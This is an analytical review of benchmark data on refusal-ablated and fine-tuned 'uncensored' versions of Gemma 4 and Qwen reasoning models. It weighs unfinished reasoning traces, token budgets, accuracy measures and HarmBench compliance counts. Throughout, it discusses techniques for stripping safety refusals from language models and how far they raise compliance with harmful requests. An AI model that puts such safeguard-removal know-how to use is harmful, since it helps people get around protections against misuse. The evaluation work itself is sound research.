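The usual tests would almost certainly miss such a fault. On 500 GSM8K problems with 200-token answers, it would spoil about five, which is within the noise. Greedy decoding would hide it if the derailing token were never the most probable one, although greedy decoding can cause loops of its own. The fault would also barely raise the KL divergence. If the edit moved 0.00005 of the probability to a token the original model never chooses and scaled down the others evenly, the divergence at that position would be about 0.00005, two thousand times smaller than the cap of 0.1.

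The calculation assumes, not quite correctly, that every token carries the same independent risk of derailing the text and that a derailed text never recovers. Reasoning models often correct their mistakes, which lowers the real failure rate. Loops raise it, because each repetition makes another more likely, and a trace that has begun to repeat itself may soon be unable to recover.

The risk is probably also uneven across prompts. Suppose one prompt in ten has ten times the risk per token and the rest have none. Short answers would still derail about 1% of the time, but 5,000-token traces would derail only about 9% of the time instead of 22%, because nearly all the vulnerable prompts would fail and the others never would. The failure rate on short answers is therefore not enough to predict the rate on long traces.

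In Young's data, an automatic filter flagged at most 0.6% of responses from any original or main edited model as empty, repetitive or unreadable. However, responses were limited to 512 tokens, and about two-thirds of those that were not refusals reached the limit, so the filter could not catch loops that would have started later. If the risk per token were constant, a rate of 0.6% over 512 tokens would grow to about 6% over 5,000 tokens and 21% over 20,000. These figures extrapolate from the highest rate observed, and the true rates could be close to zero. Measuring them requires letting the original and edited models write full traces and counting how many finish.

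## Twelve modified versions of Gemma 4 12B: reasoning that does not finish

The fullest public count of unfinished traces covers Gemma 4 12B, a reasoning model that Google released on June 3, 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 12B*. By August, hobbyists had published at least a dozen modified versions meant to refuse less. The hobbyist who tested Gemma 4 E4B, working alone, also ran twelve of these versions and the original through the same tests and reported the results in *Gemma 4 12B Unified*. The comparison took about 165 hours of computing on a single graphics card, and the data are public.

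### The versions and the test

Ten of the twelve versions edit the model's weights directly. Gemma 4 12B stores its weights in 666 tensors (blocks of numbers), and the edits change between 12 and 620 of them. Most of these edits are forms of refusal ablation, though the maker of the broadest one has not disclosed the method. The other two versions are adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a user adds to the original model after fine-tuning has produced them.

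All 13 models attempted the 1,319 problems of the GSM8K test set with thinking on. The original model failed to give a final answer to 100 of them, although a capable model should rarely need a long trace for school mathematics.

The tester calls every such failure a thinking loop, but the data don't establish this, because the report gives no token budget for GSM8K and describes no check of the traces for repeated text. Some traces may have been long but still making progress. A larger token budget would let those traces finish, but it would not help a model that is repeating one phrase. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counted a response as looping only if it contained the same long sequence of words at least 20 times.

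Some cases fall in between. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studied other Gemma 4 models as they tried to write long factual lists. Some traces repeated a phrase word for word. In others, the model produced thousands of tokens rewording its uncertainty about a single fact it could not recall. A check for exact repetition can miss this second pattern.

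### Three numbers for one score

With N problems, U unfinished traces and C correct answers, the three figures that the tester reports are

headline accuracy = C / N

unfinished share = U / N

answered-only accuracy = C / (N − U)

Headline accuracy equals answered-only accuracy multiplied by the share of traces that finished. It can therefore fall because the model gets more answers wrong or because it gives fewer answers. The results for the original and five of the modified versions were as follows:

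| Version | Headline accuracy | Unfinished share | Answered-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 7.6% | 88.7% |
| Edit of 12 tensors | 66.9% | 24.0% | 88.0% |
| Edit of 66 tensors, one direction removed | 81.3% | 8.6% | 89.0% |
| Edit of 329 tensors | 71.4% | 19.6% | 88.9% |
| Broadest edit, 620 tensors | 53.1% | 38.2% | 86.0% |
| Broader of the two adapters | 81.5% | 8.3% | 88.9% |

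The version with 12 edited tensors left 317 of 1,319 traces unfinished. It answered about 882 problems correctly, which is 88.0% of the 1,002 it finished but only 66.9% of the full set. The original left 100 traces unfinished and solved 1,081 problems. The edited version solved about 199 fewer problems and left 217 more unfinished.

The rise in unfinished traces is about twelve times its standard error, too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the 0.7-point fall in answered-only accuracy, which is half its standard error. The tester concludes that the edited version's lower headline score reflects "reasoning-loop failure, not capability loss".

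### Which problems went unanswered

That conclusion depends on the 317 unanswered problems being about as hard as the rest. If they were harder, the edited version was scored on easier problems than the original, and equal scores on answered problems would hide a real loss. For this reason, *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of how language models read legal documents, warns against comparing accuracy on completed responses with accuracy on the full set.

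The totals alone leave a wide range for the edited version's true score. It is 66.9% if the model would have failed all 317 problems, and (882 + 317) / 1,319 = 90.9% if it would have solved them all. The same calculation for the original gives 82.0% to 89.5%, which lies entirely inside the edited version's range. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) reports this kind of upper bound alongside the other two accuracy figures. In one of its test runs, 185 of 8,640 responses were missing, so its range was only 2.1 points wide, compared with 24 points for the edit of 12 tensors.

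Harder problems tend to produce more unfinished traces. Pipis and colleagues sorted competition mathematics problems by difficulty and ran a small distilled model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, on them with greedy decoding. It looped on 51% of the hard problems and 13% of the easy ones. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested eight models with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Fewer than 1% of responses reached the limit on MATH-500, a set of mostly easier problems, but the four reasoning models reached it 7% to 11% of the time on AIME. None of these models had been uncensored, and GSM8K is much easier than AIME, so the pattern may be weaker here.

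A rough calculation shows how large a loss of accuracy a similar pattern could hide. Assume that the edited version also failed to finish every problem the original left unfinished. Then only the original finished the other 217 problems that the edited version left unfinished. The original got 1,081 of its 1,219 answers right and 138 wrong. Suppose the edited version was four times as likely to leave a problem unfinished if the original had got it wrong, which is close to the ratio that Pipis and colleagues found between hard and easy problems. The 217 would then include about 144 problems that the original solved. On the 1,002 problems that both models answered, the original would have scored about 93.5%. The edited version scored 88.0% on them, so the loss would be 5.5 points instead of 0.7.

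Across the other versions, answered-only accuracy does not rise as more traces go unfinished. In the four versions with the highest unfinished shares, it ranges from 86.0% to 88.9%, all close to the original's 88.7%. It should rise if unfinished traces fell mainly on hard problems and the edits did no other harm. Unfinished traces may therefore be about equally common on easy and hard problems. Alternatively, they may fall mainly on hard problems while the heavier edits also cause more wrong answers, which would roughly cancel the advantage of skipping hard problems. That would not require much coincidence, since a more damaging edit could well increase both kinds of failure.

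An unfinished trace may also contain the right answer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that reach a correct answer, fail to recognize it and keep checking. An edit that weakened a model's ability to stop could produce many such traces without harming its mathematical ability. *Know When to Stop* (2026) discusses cases in which further reasoning leads a model from a correct answer to a wrong one, often after it expresses doubt. Searching the 317 traces for the correct answers would roughly show how many problems the model had solved along the way.

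Comparing the two models on the same problems would narrow the range. One could check how often the original solved the problems that only the edited version left unfinished. If it solved about 89% of them, they were of ordinary difficulty. One could also compare the models only on problems that both answered. Both comparisons require results for individual problems but no new runs.

### Losses on tests without a trace

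Other tests in the comparison make it doubtful that ability survived intact. The broadest edit lowered the MMLU-Pro score from 50.0% to 27.6% and the score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, from 72.9% to 50.7%. The tester scored both by likelihood, without a reasoning trace, so loops can't have caused these losses. The fall of only 2.7 points in answered-only accuracy on GSM8K is therefore a poor measure of the damage from this edit.

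The edit of 12 tensors also scored 5.6 points lower on MMLU-Pro, about nine times the standard error for a test of roughly 12,000 questions. Scores fell by 3.9 points on BBH and by 14.3 on TruthfulQA, where many uncensored models lose points. The MMLU-Pro drop is hard to reconcile with the tester's interpretation that the edit left reasoning alone, which is based on the large TruthfulQA loss combined with steady answered-only accuracy.

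But likelihood scores leave out the benefit of thinking. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the original model scored 77.2% on MMLU-Pro with thinking on, 27 points above the tester's figure. An edited version might recover part of its loss by thinking, or lose more if its traces often failed to finish. The tester did not run MMLU-Pro with thinking on, so the size of the loss in normal use is unknown.

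An edit can also lower GSM8K scores without leaving any traces unfinished. When the same tester ran Gemma 4 E4B and its modified versions, every GSM8K response contained an answer. One maker had published heavily edited versions of both E4B and the 12B model. In the E4B version, accuracy fell from 87.0% to 66.0%, entirely because of wrong or wrongly formatted answers. In the 12B version, headline accuracy fell from 82.0% to 68.1%, mostly because 280 traces did not finish. The headline score alone does not distinguish these causes, so missing answers need to be counted separately.

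### What predicts an unfinished trace

The ten weight edits differ enough that we can compare several possible predictors. Each row of the table is one edited version, and the last two columns give the change from the original in percentage points.

| Tensors changed | Structure of the edit | KL divergence | Unfinished on GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | One direction | 0.843 | 24.0% | −5.6 | −5.4 |
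| 16 | One direction | 0.181 | 8.3% | −6.2 | +0.4 |
| 56 | One direction | 0.064 | 8.0% | −0.2 | +1.3 |
| 58 | One direction | 0.090 | 7.7% | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| 60 | Several directions | 0.193 | 8.3% | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| 66 | One direction | 0.087 | 8.6% | −2.0 | +0.9 |
| 86 | Several directions | 0.282 | 6.9% | −1.3 | +0.9 |
| 144 | Several directions | 0.532 | 21.2% | −10.8 | −3.3 |
| 329 | Mostly one direction | 0.242 | 19.6% | −4.9 | −3.9 |
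| 620 | Broad, no clear direction | 2.279 | 38.2% | −22.4 | −11.3 |

Four versions left about 20% to 38% of their traces unfinished. The other six left between 6.9% and 8.6% unfinished, and their differences from the original model's 7.6% could not be distinguished from chance.

The number of tensors changed is an unreliable predictor of the unfinished share. The three versions with the most changed tensors all had high unfinished shares, but so did the version with the fewest. Another version, with only slightly more changed tensors than that one (16), had an unfinished share of only 8.3%. Across the ten versions, the rank correlation between tensors changed and unfinished share is about 0.3. The average size of the change to each tensor is no better a predictor, since it was smallest in the version that failed to finish most often.

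First-token KL divergence does somewhat better, with a rank correlation of about 0.64. All three versions above 0.5 often failed to finish, and none below 0.2 did. Between those values, it doesn't separate the versions at 0.242 and 0.282, whose median divergences were also almost identical, at about 0.05. Young's near-zero correlation is compatible with this because all the models it covered were below 0.1.

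The structure of the edit doesn't determine whether the unfinished share is high either. The share was high for one of the five edits that removed a single direction and for three of the other five.

IFEval, the instruction-following test, separates the two groups best. All four versions with many unfinished traces lost at least 3.3 points on it, and none of the other six lost more than 0.4. With only ten versions, some predictor was likely to fit this well by chance. A loss of 3.3 points on IFEval's 541 prompts is also less than twice its standard error. IFEval requires written responses, so some of the losses may come from responses that never finished.

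An edited model can comply with many more harmful requests and still finish its reasoning about as often as the original. The tester sent each model 400 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful prompts, and had another language model judge the responses. The original complied with 84. The version with 66 edited tensors complied with 343 and finished its mathematics about as often as the original. The version with the broadest edit complied with 268. Its count may be lower than 343 partly because the judge counted a trace as a refusal if it looped without producing anything usable. The judge recorded 132 refusals for this version, and the version left 126 requests without a final answer.

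The tester infers that where an edit lands matters more than how much it changes. The contrast between 12 and 16 tensors fits this, but the two edits also came from different methods, so this single comparison cannot isolate the effect of location. Lazaridis and colleagues provide better evidence. They changed a few components in four other Gemma 4 models to reduce loops on long lists. In Gemma 4 E4B, they silenced three of 430,080 neurons. On prompts and random seeds they had not used to choose the edits, loops across the four models fell from 46 to 12 in 384 responses. Random edits of the same size did not have the same effect in several of the models, including E4B, though in others the difference was unclear.

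If a very small edit can stop loops, a small edit elsewhere could plausibly start them, but it is harder to predict where. Lazaridis and colleagues ranked components by how much each contributed to a loop, but the rankings changed from one looping response to the next, so the researchers had to test candidate edits on complete responses.

The size of the changes matters even when they are made to the same tensors. In its tests of Gemma 4 E4B, DreamFast found two versions that changed the same 381 tensors, but the average change was 7.5 times as large in one as in the other. The version with the larger changes is the one that fell to 66.0% on GSM8K. The other scored 87.2%, about the same as the original, but its changes removed no refusals.

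### Unfinished traces on harmful requests

Yamaguchi and colleagues counted unfinished traces only on harmful prompts, so they could not distinguish models that got stuck on whether to refuse from models that struggled with any long text. The Gemma comparison also includes mathematics problems, and its results suggest that both kinds of failure may occur.

The original model reached the 8,096-token limit on 58 of the 400 HarmBench requests (14.5%). The version with the broadest edit reached it on 131, and the version with 329 edited tensors reached it on 100. Both edited versions also left a high share of GSM8K problems unfinished. Those are math problems that give a model no reason to refuse, so prolonged reasoning about whether to refuse can't be the whole explanation.

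The 86-tensor edit finished its mathematics slightly more often than the original model, but it reached the token limit on 88 harmful requests, compared with 81 for the 12-tensor edit. The increase over the original in harmful requests that reached the limit is nearly three times its standard error. In 86 of these cases the model gave no final answer, so it ran out of tokens while reasoning rather than while writing a long answer. The mathematics result (GSM8K) for this edit comes from a separate run later in August, after the first run had to be recovered.

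This pattern could come from a conflict between a learned habit of refusing and an edit that blocks it, but there are more ordinary explanations. A trace that plans a detailed answer is longer than one that ends in a quick refusal. In addition, a quarter of the HarmBench requests are for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, and the tester describes traces that repeatedly try to recall the words. Lazaridis and colleagues saw unmodified models circle over half-remembered facts in a similar way. Breaking down the unfinished traces by type of request would help separate these causes.

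The two tests also differed in setup. For the main HarmBench run, the tester left the model's thinking setting at its default, which is off. Most versions wrote long traces anyway, and the original model's averaged more than 6,000 characters. The figures are more useful for comparing versions on the same requests than for comparing harmful requests with mathematics.

### The two adapters

Two of the E4B versions showed that fine-tuning can damage reasoning at least as badly as refusal ablation. One of them was trained on 2,300 reasoning traces from a Claude model. The two adapters for Gemma 4 12B did not cause a comparable loss.

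Their author used a form of self-distillation. The model writes a response to a training prompt, and a teacher model whose refusals have already been ablated supplies its probabilities for each next token. Training moves the model's probabilities toward the teacher's. The model therefore trains on text in its own style, including its own way of reasoning, rather than on another model's traces.

The broader adapter raised compliance on HarmBench from 84 to 318 of 400 requests. It left 110 GSM8K traces unfinished, against 100 for the original, and its accuracy on the problems it answered was 88.9%. The narrower adapter, which targets cybersecurity, complied with 24 of 67 cybercrime requests, up from 7, and still refused nearly all requests involving chemical or biological harm or harassment. Its compliance fell from 56 to 38 of the 100 copyright requests and rose from 18 to 25 of the 65 misinformation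 requests. The narrower adapter left 113 GSM8K traces unfinished. The author describes the adapted model as getting stuck slightly more often, but differences of 10 and 13 traces could be due to chance.

These results fit the idea that training on a model's own traces protects its reasoning. They don't prove it, because the adapters also make very small changes to the weights, which could explain the results too. Saving the adapted weights at Gemma's usual precision rounds most of these changes away. The tester noticed this in the merged files that the author also distributes, so they ran the adapters separately at higher precision. The scores therefore describe the adapters, and the merged files should behave much more like the original model.

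### Unfinished traces that the test caused

In the first attempt to run GSM8K, about 92% of responses came back empty, which the tester traced to two settings. The prompt included five worked examples, a common practice with models that don't write traces, and these led the model to rework its formatting repeatedly. The program also stopped the model whenever it wrote "Question:". This rule keeps a chat model from inventing the next problem, but a reasoning model may write the same thing in the middle of its trace. The tester removed the examples and the stopping rule together, so how much each contributed is unknown.

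The mistake is easy to make with lm-evaluation-harness, the popular program the tester used. Its documentation, *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting*, notes that leaving the number of examples unspecified may not be the same as setting it to zero, because a task can have its own default. If the tester had run only an edited version, 92% empty responses might have looked like catastrophic damage from the edit.

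The program that runs a model and the template that formats its conversations can also affect how often it loops. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B fell into repetition in 13% of episodes with one such program and in under 1% with another, with identical weights. In *gemma-4-12B-it*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user tested the unmodified Gemma 4 12B on one long prompt for an AI agent. The model looped while thinking in 25% to 46% of 48 runs, depending on which of four templates was used.

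All 13 models in the main comparison were run on GSM8K with the corrected settings, so the original error can't account for the differences between them. The size of those differences may still depend on the decoding method. Pipis and colleagues found that loops are common with greedy decoding and largely disappear with more random sampling. GSM8K runs normally use greedy decoding. If this one did, people who sample at Google's recommended temperature of 1.0 may see fewer unfinished traces from the edited versions, and perhaps a smaller gap between them and the original.

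## Qwen3.5 from 2B to 27B: thinking cut off by the token budget

Before the Gemma comparisons, DreamFast tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5 reasoning models with about 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each April 2026 report compares the original model with three versions that others had made by refusal ablation. FriendliAI, a company that runs models for customers, hosts copies of the reports.

In the first results, ablation appeared to make the 27B model far better at school mathematics. Most of that gain came from a token budget too small for the original model to finish its thinking.

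### An apparent gain of 26 points

By default, lm-evaluation-harness limits each response to 256 tokens. With that limit, the original 27B model solved 34.5% of GSM8K problems, and a version with 89 edited tensors solved 60.3%. The original tended to discuss its approach at length, and 53% of its responses ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, so its score could not have exceeded 47%. The edited version wrote more concisely, so more of its answers fit within the limit.

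DreamFast noticed the problem and reran the test with 2,048 tokens. The original scored 83.9% and the edited version 91.5%, so the gap fell from 25.8 points to 7.6.

Reporting answered-only accuracy would not have fixed the first test, because it would have understated the original model's accuracy. At 256 tokens, the original got 34.5 / 47 = 73% of its finished responses right, compared with the 84% it later scored on the whole set. If decoding was greedy, as it normally is for GSM8K, a larger budget leaves finished responses unchanged. In that case, all 49.4 points of improvement came from the 53% of responses that had run out of tokens, and the model got about 93% of those right. Its long responses were therefore more accurate than its short ones, perhaps because the short ones skipped some of the working. The concern in the Gemma comparison was the opposite, that answered-only accuracy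 was too high.

A similar error may lie behind a larger claim about the 9B model. *Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated*, by darkengross, reports that ablation and further fine-tuning raised the model's GSM8K score from 34.5% to 83.0%, and concludes that reasoning improved. The test used 200 problems with thinking off, and the page gives no token budget. DreamFast measured 87.6% for the same original model at 2,048 tokens, so the low starting score was probably due to how the test was run. Compared with 87.6%, 83.0% would be a small loss, although a difference of that size on 200 problems could be due to chance.

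### Is 2,048 tokens enough?

The larger budget still cut off some responses in the smaller models. The table gives GSM8K scores at 2,048 tokens.

| Size | Original | Range of the three edited versions | Responses that ran out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 57.1% | 56.6–57.4% | about 4.5% |
| 4B | 74.3% | 68.8–73.7% | 2.2% to about 17%, depending on the version |
| 9B | 87.6% | 82.0–86.0% | 3–4% |
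| 27B | 83.9% | 84.2–91.5% | not reported |

DreamFast calls the 89-tensor version's remaining advantage genuine. The advantage is about six times its standard error, so chance can't explain it, but the token budget still might. The gap would disappear if 8% of the original's responses were still running out of tokens, the original would otherwise have solved 93% of those problems, and the edited version lost no correct answers this way. The original 4B model ran out of tokens on 14% of problems, so 8% is plausible.

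DreamFast's next comparison, of the newer Qwen3.6-27B, makes this explanation more likely. Featherless' *Qwen3.6-27B-Uncensored-HauhauCS-Aggressive-Safetensor-Benchmark* (2026) reports that an edited version of that model scored 96.6% on GSM8K, only 0.4 points above the original, after an adjustment, presumably for missing answers. The summary attributes the edited version's unadjusted gain to shorter thinking that fits the budget rather than better mathematics. The model and the edit are different, so the result can't settle the question for Qwen3.5.

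FriendliAI's *Thinking comparison*, which tests a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.6-27B, used a much larger budget, up to 15,000 tokens per GSM8K problem. It also counted loops separately from traces that were too long. On a set of other benchmarks, fine-tuning reduced unfinished traces from 2.9% to 0.4%, while loops stayed near 0.2%. So most of the unfinished traces before fine-tuning were not loops, and some might have finished with a larger budget. Running the Qwen3.5-27B pair at 15,000 tokens would show how much of the 7.6 points remains.

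The scores also depend on the scoring rule. Accepting the last number in the response usually raises a model's score, but it lowered the original Qwen3.5-27B's from 83.9% under strict matching to 75.9%. So on at least 8% of problems, the original wrote the correct answer in the expected form and then wrote other numbers. Under the looser rule, the 89-tensor version's lead grows to 11.4 points, and the lead of another version, with 128 edited tensors, grows from about 2 points to 8. Some of the difference between these models may come from when they stop writing.

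### Compressed weights

DreamFast ran the smaller models at their normal 16-bit precision but compressed the 27B model's weights to 4 bits so that it would fit on one graphics card. The compression may be one reason the original 27B model scored below the original 9B model on GSM8K, and it makes damage hard to compare across sizes. DreamFast argues that ablation damages larger models more, which fits the losses on TruthfulQA, but on GSM8K the ablated 27B versions all scored at least as well as the original.

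DreamFast says that compression lowers the scores but preserves the differences between versions. Tests without a reasoning trace give this some support. The 128-tensor version lost 7.0 points on one form of TruthfulQA in the 4-bit test. The blog post *I bet abliteration's cost was sloppy implementation* reports a loss of 7.02 points for what appears to be the same version, presumably with uncompressed weights.

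It is less clear that the differences survive over a long trace, where small errors can build up. DreamFast and AEON-7 disagreed about this in the case of AEON-7's modified Qwen3.6-27B, which took 11 hours to finish GSM8K, compared with one or two hours for the other models, and ran out of its reasoning budget most often. AEON-7 replied in *Qwen3.6-27B-AEON-Ultimate-Uncensored-BF16* that the kind of 4-bit compression used loses too much information and that modified models are especially sensitive to it. DreamFast pointed out that every model in the comparison had the same compression.

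Compressing all the versions identically makes the test fair only if compression harms them equally, which is disputed. AEON-7 gave no measurements showing that it harms them unequally. Testing the original and the edited version at both precisions would show whether it does. If the gap between them were much larger at 4 bits, compression would be part of the cause.

### When damage makes traces shorter

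The 4B model provides the clearest case of an edit that shortened reasoning and made it worse. FriendliAI's copy of that report lists the three edited versions with 29, 83 and 120 changed tensors. The 120-tensor version scored lowest on GSM8K, at 68.84% against the original's 74.30%, but only 2.2% of its responses ran out of tokens, compared with about 14% of the original's. DreamFast attributes the shorter output to degraded reasoning.

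The headline scores probably understate the damage:

| Version of the 4B model | Headline accuracy | Ran out of tokens | Answered-only accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.3% | about 14% | about 86% |
| 83 tensors edited | 71.7% | about 17% | about 86% |
| 120 tensors edited | 68.8% | 2.2% | about 70% |

The 120-tensor version is 5.5 points behind the original on overall accuracy but about 16 points behind on the problems each model answered. The overall gap is smaller because the token budget cut off the original's long traces more often than the damaged version's short ones. With an even smaller budget, the damaged version might have scored higher than the original.

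The conclusion here doesn't depend on answered-only accuracy, which can mislead, as the 27B model showed. Even if the 120-tensor version had solved every problem it failed to finish, it would have scored only 71.0%, below the original's score with 14% of its responses missing. The true loss is between 3 and 20 points. The same conclusion couldn't be drawn for the 12-tensor edit of Gemma 4 12B, because its range of possible scores overlapped the original's.

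By contrast, the 83-tensor version's overall score fell by 2.6 points, but its accuracy on the questions it answered was about the same as the original's. The extra unfinished responses are enough to explain the drop.

Short traces may not have caused the wrong answers. The 120-tensor version also lost 5.9 points on MMLU, which normally requires no generated text, so the edit did more than shorten the model's reasoning. It could have had two separate effects, weakening the model's knowledge and its habit of checking its work. Comparing accuracy on traces of similar length would help test whether length matters. If the edited version does just as badly on those, length is not the main problem.

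First-token KL divergence was a warning sign in this case, at 3.65 for the 120-tensor version and no more than 0.04 for the other two. But the version with the highest divergence left the fewest traces unfinished here and the most in the Gemma 4 12B comparison, so even a very high value doesn't indicate whether traces will become longer or shorter.

The effect is smaller at the other sizes. In FriendliAI's copy of the 2B report, GSM8K scores changed by at most half a point, which is within the noise. In the 9B comparison, also from FriendliAI's copy, the three edited versions lost 1.7, 2.7 and 5.7 points. The largest loss is about four times its standard error. Only 3–4% of responses ran out of tokens, so at least some of that loss must come from wrong answers in finished responses.

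### Unfinished traces on harmful requests

DreamFast also gave each 27B version the 400 HarmBench requests, again with 2,048 tokens.

| Version of the 27B model | Refusals after review | Unfinished traces |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 398 | 0 |
| 89 tensors edited | 1 | 0 |
| 128 tensors edited | 45 | 30 |
| 195 tensors edited | 0 | 34 |

The original model had no traces cut off, but that is weak evidence about its reasoning, because it refused almost everything and a refusal seldom needs a long trace. Comparing the edited versions is more useful, because the 89-tensor version complied nearly every time and still finished every trace. Removing refusals therefore doesn't by itself make this model run out of tokens.

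The other two versions left traces unfinished about equally often, but on different requests. In the 128-tensor version, 21 of the 30 unfinished traces came from requests for copyrighted text, where the model went over its recollection of the wording line by line. In the 195-tensor version, 25 of the 34 came from two other categories. Neither pattern shows that the model was looping.

DreamFast suggests that the 89-tensor edit suppressed extended thinking entirely. The evidence is that the edited model left no traces unfinished. That could also happen if the model still reasoned but stopped within the token budget, or if it closed its trace early and reasoned in the answer instead, since the count includes only responses with an empty answer.

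The GSM8K results suggest that "entirely" is too strong. This version's score rose by 31.2 points when the budget rose from 256 to 2,048 tokens. With greedy decoding, the extra correct answers must have come from responses longer than 256 tokens, so the edited model still exceeded that length on at least 31% of the problems, though the extra length could be in the trace or the answer. The 4B model edited with the same tool also left a HarmBench trace unfinished, so the tool does not always suppress long thinking.

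Confirming the suggestion would require measuring the trace and answer lengths of every response and counting the empty traces. The lengths should cover harmless problems as well as harmful requests, because the original model mostly refuses harmful requests, so its traces there are short for a reason unrelated to how well it can think. In DreamFast's tests of Gemma 4 E4B, for example, all 23 modified versions averaged longer traces on HarmBench than the original.

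The published GSM8K response lengths don't support DreamFast's further claim that ablation shortens thinking in Gemma 4 E4B and that this can improve its mathematics. Of the 16 modified versions that scored above the original, eight had longer average responses than the original and eight had shorter ones. Most of these averages are between 300 and 450 characters, so they probably cover only the final answers, and the length of the traces remains unknown.

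### Scoring a trace that never reached an answer

In the Qwen3.5 tests, DreamFast read each unfinished trace and classified it by the answer it seemed to be heading toward. DreamFast counted all 64 unfinished traces from the 27B versions as compliance. The 195-tensor version therefore has a reported compliance rate of 100%, although it answered only 366 of the 400 requests (91.5%). The 128-tensor version has a reported rate of 88.8%, but it gave a compliant answer to only 81.3% of requests.

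The traces may give a fair idea of whether a model is willing to comply, since Ri and colleagues found that the outcome is usually settled early. But the later Gemma 4 12B comparison counted loops without usable content as refusals, so the same kind of failure could raise the compliance rate in the Qwen3.5 comparison and lower it in the Gemma one.

The budget can also change whether an answer looks like a refusal. One edited 2B model appeared to refuse a request at 512 tokens but complied with it at 2,048. The response may have opened like a refusal, with the shorter budget ending it before the model went on to comply. DreamFast suggests instead that the short budget made the model's remaining caution more likely to prevail. However, the model can't see its budget, which only determines when the software stops it, so with the same greedy decoding the first 512 tokens should be the same in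 both runs. Small numerical differences between runs could also have changed the outcome.

### Answers that open as refusals and then comply

The three edited 27B versions produced 50 answers that opened with refusal language or a disclaimer and then complied in full. The 89-tensor version produced 22 of them, the 195-tensor version 16 and the 128-tensor version 12. An automatic classifier labeled all 50 as refusals, and DreamFast changed the labels after reading the answers. Without that review, the 89-tensor version would have appeared to refuse 23 requests instead of one.

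Keyword classifiers detect refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I cannot". This works reasonably well on an unmodified chat model, where the opening words usually determine what follows. After refusal ablation, a model can open with a refusal phrase and then comply. The reasoning trace and the answer can also conflict, as in distilled DeepSeek-R1 models.

Keyword counts can also miss refusals. Review found ten refusals from the 29-tensor version of the 4B model, but the automatic classifier seems to have caught only one. Most of the others avoided the request without using a standard refusal phrase. darkengross found a much larger error of this kind in a 9B model after ablation alone. The edit removed the usual refusal phrases, but another model judged that only 8.7% of the responses to 150 harmful prompts complied.

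The errors don't reliably cancel out. In *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, a keyword count put compliance 13.3 points lower than a judge model did for one version and 8.0 points higher for another. In two further runs with thinking explicitly turned on, the discrepancy grew to between 16 and 19 points. An error that large can change which edit appears to remove the most refusals, and so which versions seem to lose the most reasoning for each refusal removed.

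## Qwen 27B: loops before and after uncensoring

Unmodified Qwen models can think for a very long time, and some of them loop. A loop count for an uncensored version is therefore hard to interpret without the original model's count.

### Long thinking in the unmodified models

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B on August 14, 2026, with three levels of reasoning effort and the highest as the default. Two days later, Willison (2026) reported in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* that thinking about even mundane requests had used up the program's default limit of 8,192 tokens. Raising the limit to 262,144 solved the problem. When Willison then asked the model to draw a pelican on a bicycle in code, it wrote 22,276 tokens of reasoning for 3,223 tokens of output.

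Some of the long thinking is useful. In *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations* (Migdał, 2026), the best scores on GPQA Diamond came at the highest effort, where the model needed around 8,000 reasoning tokens.

A user on Qwen's Hugging Face discussion page reported much longer traces. Given a large coding task, such as a 5,000-token project plan, Qwen3.8-27B reasoned for 20,000 to more than 55,000 tokens before it wrote any code. The user said that choosing low effort didn't help because it only adds a request for brevity to the prompt. The user calls this a loop, but describes the model drafting the whole program in its trace and repeatedly rechecking it, which may be slow progress rather than repetition.

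In a log published by NC-Bench (2026), a much larger related model, Qwen3.5-397B, gets stuck in a clear loop. Instead of writing the story it was supposed to write, it alternates between a reminder to avoid markdown formatting and the sentence "Okay, I will write the story," repeating both word for word.

The best-known figures on how often Qwen3.5 loops come from Moonglade's *Why Qwen3.5 Falls Into Infinite Thinking*, a developer's blog post. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, 17.4% of outputs from an unmodified Qwen3.5 model never closed their reasoning trace. The share was about 6% on easy problems and 27.5% on hard ones. Of the unfinished traces, 84% had a repetition rate above 30%, so about 15% of all outputs were both unfinished and highly repetitive.

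Moonglade credits these numbers to issue report 88 but doesn't state the model size, token budget or sampling settings. The original report could not be traced, so the figures can't serve as a baseline for the 27B model. The post also doesn't define the repetition rate or give it for traces that finished. Reasoning about code naturally repeats variable names and whole lines, so some successful traces might also exceed 30%.

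FriendliAI's comparison, described earlier, found a far lower rate, with loops in only about 0.2% of the unmodified Qwen3.6-27B's responses on other benchmarks. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 70 and come from different models, problems and definitions, so a single loop rate for "unmodified Qwen" would not be of much use.

### The eight-version comparison

Daily News' *Abliterlitics Benchmarks 8 Uncensored Qwen 27B Variants Across 167 GPU Hours* summarizes a 2026 test that compared eight uncensored versions of a Qwen 27B model with the original. The most heavily edited version, with changes to 841 of 850 tensors, got stuck in thinking loops in 44.8% of responses. The tester was probably DreamFast, whose testing toolkit is called Abliterlitics, but the tester's own report could not be found.

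The summary doesn't specify the Qwen release, but it was most likely Qwen3.8-27B. One of the eight versions came from orcarouter, and jenerallee78's *Qwen3.8-27B-Abliterated-SFT* lists an edit of Qwen3.8-27B by the same maker. An earlier comparison with the same toolkit, summarized in Techyon's *Abliteration Forensics on Qwen3.6-27B*, covered five versions of the previous release, none by orcarouter. This isn't certain, because a maker can edit more than one release.

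The missing baseline is a bigger problem. The tester also ran the original model, but Daily News doesn't report its loop rate, and neither does any other published source. The edit would account for nearly all of the 44.8% if the original looped in 2% of responses, but only about a third of it if the original looped in 30%.

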